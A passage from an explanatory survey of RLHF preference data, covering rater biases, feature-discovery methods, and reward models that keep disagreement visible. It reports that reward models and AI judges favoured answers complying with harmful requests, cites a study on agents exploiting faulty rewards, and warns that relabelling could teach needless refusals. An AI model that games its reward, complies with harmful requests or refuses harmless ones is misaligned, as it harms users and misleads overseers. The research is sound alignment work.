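Expert raters also prefer longer answers, but less strongly than other raters do. On the MultiPref data, Findeis reports a verbosity score of 30 to 32 for expert raters, 37 for other raters and 38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing the human raters with GPT-4 Turbo would therefore have slightly strengthened the preference.

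Models that do well with such voters may differ a lot from the ones people otherwise use. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a separate experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena. Findeis compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts and found the Arena version more verbose in at least 97% of pairs. It was also more enthusiastic and used more bold and italic text. The comparison doesn't show why the two versions differed, but tuning a model to win Arena votes would probably change it in the same direction. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in the opposite direction, with less verbose answers and much less formatting.

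### Finding features without a suspect

Tests like these only find features that somebody thought to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that extracts the features from the data instead.

First, an embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. Subtracting the list for answer B from the list for answer A gives a vector $e_\Delta$ that represents how the two differ. People can't interpret this vector directly, because any one of its numbers may mix tone, topic, format and other features.

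Next, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes 32 features and sets all but the strongest to zero, leaving about four per pair, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the vector $e_\Delta$ from those. Because so few features are kept for each pair, each one tends to represent a single recognisable difference, such as "uses emojis". A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if B does. Up to this point, they haven't used the raters' choices.

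To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the two answers. A smaller model then uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the labels correlate significantly with its values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 when they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data. Even with the autoencoder, the average correlation was just 0.33, so the names are only approximate, and Movva and colleagues advise reading a range of pairs before relying on a name.

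In the last step, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, both in standard deviations, and $\alpha$ allows for a general tendency to choose A. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4, increasing the feature by one standard deviation raises the chance that a rater chooses A from 50% to about 60% in an evenly matched pair. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from seeming to be preferred only because it makes answers longer.

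### What people rewarded in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the change in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature, at equal length. The Reddit data come from upvotes on comments that people wrote, not from raters' judgements of AI answers.

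| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Stays optimistic and omits criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
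| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Raters across the datasets preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most of their other preferences depended on the dataset. For example, they liked flippant jokes on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but disliked them in HH-RLHF. Many developers mix several datasets and may be training on opposite preferences without knowing it.

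Raters in HH-RLHF preferred direct advice to clarifying questions and disliked expressions of uncertainty. They may have been right on most of those prompts, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise all questions and expressions of doubt, including those that an ambiguous request calls for.

The features explain much, but not all, of people's choices. Movva and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen comparison that answer A won above a randomly chosen one that answer B won. Guessing would score 50%. The sparse features averaged 67.2% and a full reward model averaged 76.6%, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they captured only 30%. The features may miss how well an answer fits its prompt, since they come from the answers alone.

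Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer, and these reasons can be used to check the features. The reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### Relabelling the harmful pairs

On Chatbot Arena, the strongest feature was often active when one answer correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the edited data.

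The paper reports that the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had been favoring unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change by more than chance would explain.

The improvement is impressive for only 1,000 changed labels, but it was measured in a reward model's benchmark scores, not in a chatbot's behaviour. The new reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and people did not judge the 1,000 pairs again. A feature that detects refusals will also pick up some needless ones, and swapping those labels teaches the reward model to favour refusing harmless requests. A developer should read a random sample of the pairs before swapping them, and afterwards test the reward model on harmless questions that sound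 dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A less drastic option is to give the suspect judgements less weight in training.

The same 1,000 votes also affect how models rank. When Movva and colleagues swapped them and recalculated a Chatbot Arena ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Written principles and reward-model scores

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from words instead of embeddings. They run Constitutional AI backwards, looking for the short list of written principles that best reproduces judgements people have already made. If $p$ stands for the raters' choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it follows the list $c$, the aim is

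$$\max_c\ \text{agreement}(p,\, p_M(c)) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c$$

A language model reads each pair of answers and proposes principles that would explain the rater's choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one of the answers or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by the number of votes that match the raters' choices minus the number that don't, and keeps the top few.

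To test the method, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a dataset, so that the worse answer counted as the winner. GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels by default, and 66% when it followed principles derived from just 65 pairs. With the original labels, the principles made hardly any difference, because GPT-4o's default choices already matched most people's preferences. Reproducing the labels is therefore good evidence for a principle only when the principle conflicts with the model's default choices.

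On real data, the method found some familiar preferences, including for long answers and numbered lists. In PRISM, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer applied to 97% of pairs and matched the rater's choice in 58% of those. Choosing the answer with a numbered list applied to 18% of pairs and matched in 72%. Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, then checked selected ones on about 13,000. The larger check matters because if 400 principles unrelated to the raters' choices each applied to 100 pairs, about 11 would match at least 60% of the choices by luck.

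Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also missed Chatbot Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. However, the team was testing its own method, and counting significant features favours narrow ones that don't overlap, whereas the written principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly with specifics. The principles' practical advantage is that a person can edit the list and use it to judge new pairs.

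Both methods describe the people's choices, but a reward model may learn something different from those choices. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined the scores of an open reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. They chose 19 features in advance and had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for them. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were "spoilers" that the reward model might learn by accident. They then regressed the score of each answer on its features:

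$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_j \beta_j f_j(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $f_j(y)$ is 1 if the answer has feature $j$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_x$ absorbs whatever is specific to the prompt. The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF to 2.09 afterwards, and the reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the training had mostly taught the intended lesson, though eloquence still earned a bonus.

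Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The odds that the reward model's ranking would newly conflict with the rater's rose by 13% when the preferred answer lost its positive tone and by 12% when the rejected answer gained one. These effects are small, but they are better evidence of a bias than the regression is because they come from changing the text.

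SEAL needs a list of candidate features, so it can't find unexpected ones. It works best after one of the other methods has suggested which features to list. The reward model also disagreed with the raters on 26% of pairs. Where it had disagreed both before and after the training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 34% of the time. The raters may have labelled those pairs carelessly, or the two language models may share a bias that the raters don't have. The models' agreement can't show which explanation is right.

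### From a correlation to a bias

None of these regressions shows that a feature caused raters' choices. Suppose raters compare answers from a strong model and a weak one, choose the strong model's answer 70% of the time, and don't care about lists. The strong model uses a list in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 20%. In pairs where only one answer has a list, that answer comes from the strong model 86% of the time. The answer with the list therefore wins 64% of the time, and a regression would show a clear preference for lists.

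This could partly explain why formatting does so well on Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models and the regression by Movva and colleagues controls only for length. It can't explain the same result in Community Alignment, where one model wrote all four answers and those written in paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 points less likely to win. (An estimated 18% of raters there preferred paragraphs, so this is partly a matter of individual taste.) But lists may also contain more concrete suggestions than paragraphs do. To separate the effect of format from that of content, an editor can turn the lists into paragraphs without changing the content and have people judge the pairs again.

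A feature's name can mislead about why raters penalise it. Answers that emphasised sustainability lost heavily in Community Alignment, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, sustainability mostly seemed irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters were probably penalising a digression. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices. A reward model might therefore learn to penalise sustainability itself, even when somebody asks how to insulate a house.

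A preference can also stay hidden if the answers never differ in the relevant way. If every answer in a dataset ends with an offer of further help, no analysis of the choices will show whether raters like such offers. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs "measurable preferences". Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but the answers they compared varied in different ways. PRISM's answers came from many models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these answers differ more in content.

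A developer can check for such gaps before paying for any judgements, because the first steps of the method need only the answers. The check covers only what an embedding represents. Movva and colleagues think embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so raters' tendency to favour confident errors would be hard to find this way.

### Who decides that a preference is a fault

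If the editing test shows that people choose lists because they are lists, the reason may be that lists help them find what they need. The developer can test this by giving one group the list and another the paragraphs, and timing how long each group takes to follow the instructions or answer questions about the text. If the list readers do better, the raters were right to reward lists. If they do no better, rewarding lists is probably harmless for recipes, but it is a fault when the list hides a gap in an argument.

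It is easier to tell whether raters are wrong to reward assertiveness, because a confident tone doesn't make a false statement true. A developer with reference answers can check whether raters approve false answers more often when those answers sound confident, which would be a mistake by the raters' own standards.

There is no such standard for refusals. The Chatbot Arena voters who chose the answer that complied with a harmful request presumably got what they wanted. Movva and colleagues call these choices "misaligned", and there is a good reason to overrule the voters when the request would help someone commit a crime, since the victims had no vote. They also list the voters' dislike of answers that avoid sexual content as potentially unsafe. Many companies would refuse to train on that preference too, but because of their policy on what to offer, not because the voters made an error.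 Whether it is an error to reward the spoilers in SEAL also depends on the task, since eloquence may distract from the substance of medical advice but is most of what people want from a wedding speech.

In practice the developer decides whether a rater preference is a bias or a value, often after seeing which features the raters reward. It is then tempting to choose whichever label is more convenient. Writing down beforehand which features should not matter, and for which kinds of request, makes this harder. The developer can also show raters what they have been rewarding and ask whether they stand by it. Raters who learn that they favour padded answers may well want to change their votes, while those who chose the plainer of two poems probably won't.

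## Training a reward model that keeps disagreement visible

When raters stand by opposite choices, many developers record only the majority's choice, so a 3–1 vote becomes the same training entry as a 4–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority choices in MultiPref and ran it on 500 new pairs. On average, the model gave the higher-scoring answer a 78.6% chance of being preferred where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and a 79.8% chance where preferences diverged.

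They also tested whether a small reward gap could identify diverging pairs, where raters had strong preferences on both sides. The usual measure is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the reward gap scored 0.458. Two large public reward models, from Skywork and NVIDIA, scored 0.494 and 0.400. The NVIDIA model would have scored 0.600 if large gaps had been treated as the sign of a dispute. Perhaps very different answers tend both to divide raters and to get very different rewards.

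A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings favoured one response over the other a little less strongly. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties. The model still scored only 0.488 at identifying the strongly disputed pairs.

### Pooled votes as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which aim the rater has in mind. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such pooled judgements ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives each answer its average share of the vote against the others:

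$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Suppose a user asks how to replace the fuse in a microwave oven, which can hold a dangerous charge after it is unplugged. Answer A gives the steps, B gives the steps with safety warnings, and C is a refusal. Sixty raters want quick help and rank the answers A, B, C. Forty care most about safety and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
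|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, steps only | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, steps with warnings | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty of the 100 raters prefer A to either alternative, but B has the highest Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's. This implies that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

Many people would call B the best answer here, so the Borda count can be a reasonable compromise. But its winner depends on which other answers raters compared, and without the refusal, A wins by 60 to 40. The rule also rewards dishonest voting. If the 60 raters who prefer A voted for the refusal whenever they saw it beside B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

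The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, and with two answers the Borda count is a majority vote. The reward model then pools comparisons across more answers only to the extent that it generalises from one prompt to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's related objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible answers and changes as developers collect data.

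Comparisons also don't show how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 3.2 points but loses the vote by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such votes, however many there are. Regression on ratings could recover it if people reported their benefit accurately on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

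Their proof assumes that each person always picks the answer they prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) instead assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Under this assumption, it obtains much less pessimistic limits on how far the trained policy can fall below the best average benefit.

### Keeping every vote

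The simplest alternative to a majority label is to train on every vote as a separate entry. Another is a soft label, which replaces the winner with the share $p$ of raters who preferred answer A. The loss is then

$$-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

Using the share of votes for each response as the training label limits the reward gap when the vote is split, as soft labels do for slight preferences. Averaging the ordinary loss over all the votes on a pair gives exactly the same formula, so in principle the two methods have the same target.

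Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), using a dataset of 10,000 small images that many people had labelled. They trained one image classifier on soft labels and another on one vote per image, drawn at random again for each pass through the data. Both were about 87% accurate, with an average gap of 1.9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Training on majority labels gave 86% accuracy and an average gap of 7.0 points. With only 5 to 50 votes per image, the classifier trained on sampled votes predicted the full spread of labels slightly better than the one trained on soft labels, but the evidence is thin because each setting had only five training runs.

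Results on preferences are less encouraging. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on every MultiPref vote, it became less decisive on both kinds of pair, giving its favoured answer an average chance of 66.9% on agreed pairs and 66.3% on diverging ones. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, found a similar weakness. Models trained on soft labels ranked disputed comments slightly above unanimous ones, but their AUROC for disagreement was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-count method.

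Even in a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model, a gap of zero between the rewards of two answers could mean that the answers are paraphrases and the raters don't care which one they get, or that the answers are poems and half the raters love one while half love the other.

### Margins and weights

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep one human choice per pair but add a margin that shrinks with expected disagreement. They had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times, with some randomness to imitate a group of raters. If $k$ of the $n$ simulated votes go to one answer, the margin is

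$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

The margin for each pair is the difference between the two responses' vote shares, so a 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. Training subtracts this margin from the reward gap, as the Llama 2 team did. At a reward gap of 1, training pushes a unanimous pair apart nearly twice as hard as an evenly split one. However, training still pushes the split pair apart, whereas a soft label of 50% would pull the two rewards together.

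To test the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 for the baseline to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the other 44. The improvement is small for so few pairs, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.43 to 0.69. Tuning could also explain part of the difference, because Padmakumar and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own model but used a public reward model as the baseline. They acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences.

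*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives disputed comparisons less weight. Its method estimates a reliability score for each rater, then weights each comparison by how strongly the reliable raters agree. This makes sense if the dissenters are careless, but if they have different tastes, it reduces the influence of the comparisons that would reveal those tastes.

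### Predicting a mean and a variance

A reward model can keep quality and disagreement apart by predicting two numbers for each answer, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. It treats the reward that a randomly chosen rater would give as a draw from a normal distribution. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the chance of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

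where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices.

Zhang and colleagues changed this in two ways. First, they use the strength of each vote. A difference in reward between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favour of A. The predicted votes depend on the standard deviation of the difference:

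| Vote | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 38% | 20% |
| Tie | 24% | 17% |
| B slightly better | 6% | 12% |
| B significantly better | 0.6% | 11% |

Both columns have the same mean, but the larger standard deviation raises the share of strong votes for the losing answer from under 1% to about 11%. If four raters cast two strong votes for A, one tie and one strong vote for B, the average loss per vote is 2.2 with the smaller standard deviation and 1.5 with the larger one. Training on such votes therefore widens the predicted spread.

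Second, Zhang and colleagues account for raters judging similar answers similarly by letting the two answers' rewards be correlated. During training, they set the correlation from the share of raters who called the pair a tie. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1.4, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2 when the rewards are independent, but only about 1 when their correlation is 0.75.

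Another model, trained for HelpSteer2, predicts the share of raters who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. Multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s gives a measure of how divisive the answer is. If the model predicted the ratings correctly, an answer rated 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 would score 0.24 on this measure, and one rated 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 would score 0.

The table compares all these models. Accuracy is the share of individual votes that a model predicted correctly, so disagreement keeps it well below 100%.

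| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, every rating | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
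| Mean and variance, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The graded version detects disagreement without losing accuracy. The improvement on MultiPref is probably real, but the test set has perhaps 55 strongly disputed pairs, so the margin of error is about ±0.09. An AUROC of 0.615 means the model ranks a disputed pair and an agreed one in the wrong order nearly two times in five. That may be good enough to choose which pairs people should read first, but it is far too unreliable for discarding pairs automatically.

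The mean-and-variance model trained on winners alone did badly in this test, but Siththaranjan and colleagues had better results with theirs. On the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, it was 68.4% accurate, against 68.2% for a standard model. They also used it to measure hidden context across a whole dataset, by calculating

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

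which is the share of the variation in reward that the answers themselves explain. Raters in one half of HH-RLHF had chosen the more helpful answer, and raters in the other half the less harmful one. The value was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together. The model had never been told that the halves used different criteria.

### Why comparisons don't fix the variance

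Answer A has a 69% chance of winning whether the mean difference is 1 with a standard deviation of 2 or 10 with a standard deviation of 20. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction. Plain comparisons therefore cannot determine the scale, however many are collected, and a predicted standard deviation of 2 has no fixed meaning. The graded votes avoid this problem if raters share the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.5, because those cutoffs set the unit.

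Fang and colleagues set the scale with two yes-or-no labels on each answer, which they call anchors. One could be "acceptable" and the other "good", with thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ on the reward scale. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances that the answer passes each threshold, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people call an answer at least acceptable and 16% call it good, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would give only one equation, which can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

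In the experiments, reward models trained on MultiPref with anchors scored 78–82% on RewardBench. A mean-and-variance model without anchors scored 73%, and Bradley–Terry models scored 72% with soft labels and 76% with majority labels. Anchors also made the predicted means and standard deviations less closely related. They helped less consistently on PPE-P, a second benchmark. With anchors from one of the AI judges, accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the soft-label model. Anchors did improve accuracy on PPE-P after training on two other datasets.

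The anchors came from another reward model or from DeepSeek's V4 models, so part of the gain may come from using a strong judge. Training the Bradley–Terry baseline on the same labels would make the comparison fairer. The labels also came from one overall score per answer, which doesn't show how much people disagree. Anchors from several human raters would test the idea better, and yes-or-no questions are easy to add to a form.

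### AI judges and split votes

AI judges also usually pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues had one judge the MultiPref pairs, with ties allowed. It picked a winner on 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed on the better answer and 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed, compared with 42.6% of pairs that most raters had called ties. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

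The researchers then used the model that predicts the share of each score to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an AI judge. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were unclear requests. The judge preferred the complying answer in all 21 cases. In six of the unclear cases, one model had asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other model's answer in five of them. A chatbot trained to ask questions or to refuse consistently may therefore score lower on the benchmark.

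Zhang and colleagues would remove contested prompts from general benchmarks. That stops the judge from scoring answers by one side's preference, but the benchmark then no longer tests how a chatbot handles them. A developer could keep those prompts in a separate set and score the answers against its own written policy.

Another option is to train the judge to predict how raters split. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards a judge with $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is its stated chance that answer B is better and $y$ is 1 if a rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of raters choose B, a judge that always says 70% earns 0.79 on average, while one that always says 100% earns 0.70. Each pair needs only one vote, because the prediction with the highest average reward is still the true share of raters who prefer B.

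With a budget of 50,000 votes, training this way on one vote for each of 50,000 prompts gave a smaller squared error (0.076) than ordinary fine-tuning on ten votes for each of 5,000 prompts (0.097). Li and colleagues conclude that it is better to spread votes over more prompts, but the training method also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading them. All the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the judge learned to predict the votes of a simulated public.

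### What the variance leaves out

A wide predicted spread could mean that raters have different values, that many of them missed a bug, or that the request was unclear. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from random error or from ties that the form has hidden. Repeated judgements by the same people measure the lasting part, since

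$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D$ is the chance that two votes on a pair disagree and $\tau$ is the amount of lasting disagreement. Letting raters abstain or call ties measures the hidden part. A developer who has both can choose between three responses: average out the error, personalise the answer, or ask for more information.

Estimating these quantities for each pair is hard. The guarantee requires about 15,000 repeats for a single pair to be 95% sure of choosing correctly when the true values lie at least 0.1 from the decision thresholds. The guarantee is conservative, and far fewer repeats sufficed in simulations, but a developer would still have to estimate the quantities for whole categories of prompts instead. Disagreement that persists across repeats may also come from error, because a rater can miss the same bug twice.

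### Averaging or caution

The developer can train the policy on the mean reward and ignore the variance. This is the right response if the disagreement is random error, and it at least has a clear rationale if the disagreement reflects taste. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that the average reward over types of user is the natural target when one policy has to serve everyone. But an average can hide a serious loss to a minority. The mean reward from a model trained on comparisons also may not equal the average benefit, as the Pell Grant example illustrates.

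A cautious developer subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, do this when choosing among finished answers, without retraining the policy. Their main rule replaces the mean reward with

$$V = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is a rater's satisfaction and β here sets the degree of caution. With β at 1, the answer with ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 is worth 1.9, and the one with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 is worth 3.3, although both average 3.4. A simpler rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

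Zou and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing answers that divide raters. The first is that a few divided ratings estimate the true average poorly. The penalty for this should shrink as ratings accumulate, falling tenfold when the number of raters rises from 5 to 500. The second is that some users will dislike the answer, which stays true however many people rate it. In their experiments, they report less disagreement and fewer very poor results, with competitive average quality. Because few answers have many human ratings, they mostly measure how much a reward model's scores vary under small perturbations instead, after checking this measure against human disagreement.

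The best evidence for caution comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues' tests of reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The cautious models scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted rewards, which for a normal distribution is $\mu-2.33\sigma$.

| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
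|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, both, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories of reward, both, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories of reward, both, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful but helpful answer pleased one set of raters and not the other, so its scores were widely spread and a cautious ranking penalised it. The new models compare less favourably with the standard model than with their own versions without caution, because those versions did worse than the standard model. Caution is more useful when nobody has recorded the raters' criteria. Here the developer knew which criterion each rater had used and could have trained two reward models instead.

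Caution may also make a policy less vulnerable to errors in the reward. Fang and colleagues got better results when they selected the best of several answers by scoring each at a lower percentile, as measured by a separate reward model used as the standard. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that a cautious policy's results varied 16 times less than an ordinary policy's when the reliability of the rewards differed greatly between answers, but only 1.5 times less when it differed little. It concerns uncertainty in the estimated reward, which more data could reduce, and describes a trade-off between risk and expected reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of an agent exploiting a faulty reward, but the tests used simple simulated environments and three synthetic annotators. The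 method also assumes that rewards are more wrong where annotators disagree more.

That assumption fails when raters share a bias. If nearly all of them approve a confident falsehood, its ratings have low variance and a cautious policy will favour it. Caution also works badly in matters of taste. A poem that 60% of readers love and 40% hate loses to one that everybody finds passable, so a chatbot trained this way may never write anything that anyone loves.

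### Asking the user

If disagreement comes from an unclear request, the person who wrote it can often settle it in one reply. Suppose 70% of users who send a prompt mean one thing and 30% mean another. Guessing the more common meaning is wrong 30% of the time, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption is less than 30% as bad as a wrong guess. For a 95–5 split, the interruption would have to be less than 5% as bad.

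This calculation needs to know how raters split over the meaning of a prompt, which differs from how much their rewards for an answer vary, because people may agree on the meaning and still score the answer very differently. A clarifying question doesn't help if raters were divided because some of them couldn't check a proof, since the user probably can't check it either. Training can also discourage clarifying questions, because the raters in HH-RLHF tended to prefer direct advice. A developer who wants the policy to ask them may need separate comparisons in which raters judge the whole exchange, including the answer that follows the user's reply.

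### Serving groups separately

Several reward models together can represent lasting differences in taste that a single model can't. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward models without knowing who cast which vote. For every pair of answers, they aim to make the weighted share of models that prefer one answer match the share of raters who prefer it. In the microwave example, a model with a weight of 60% that ranks the answers A, B, C and one with a weight of 40% that ranks them B, C, A match the vote split on every pair exactly.

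Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a set of reward models that matches the vote shares exactly is computationally hard in general, but that a small set can come close. The number of models needed grows at most in proportion to one over the permitted error. In practice, they add one model at a time and train each on the votes that the earlier ones fit badly. Their sets matched vote shares better than any single ranking could. A single ranking is a weak baseline, because it predicts that all raters agree on every comparison, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split.

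The developer can then train a policy on each reward model. A chatbot could show several policies' answers, merge them into one answer, let the user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. Showing several answers suits a question about public policy or a request for ideas, and random choice suits creative work, where the aim is variety across many users.

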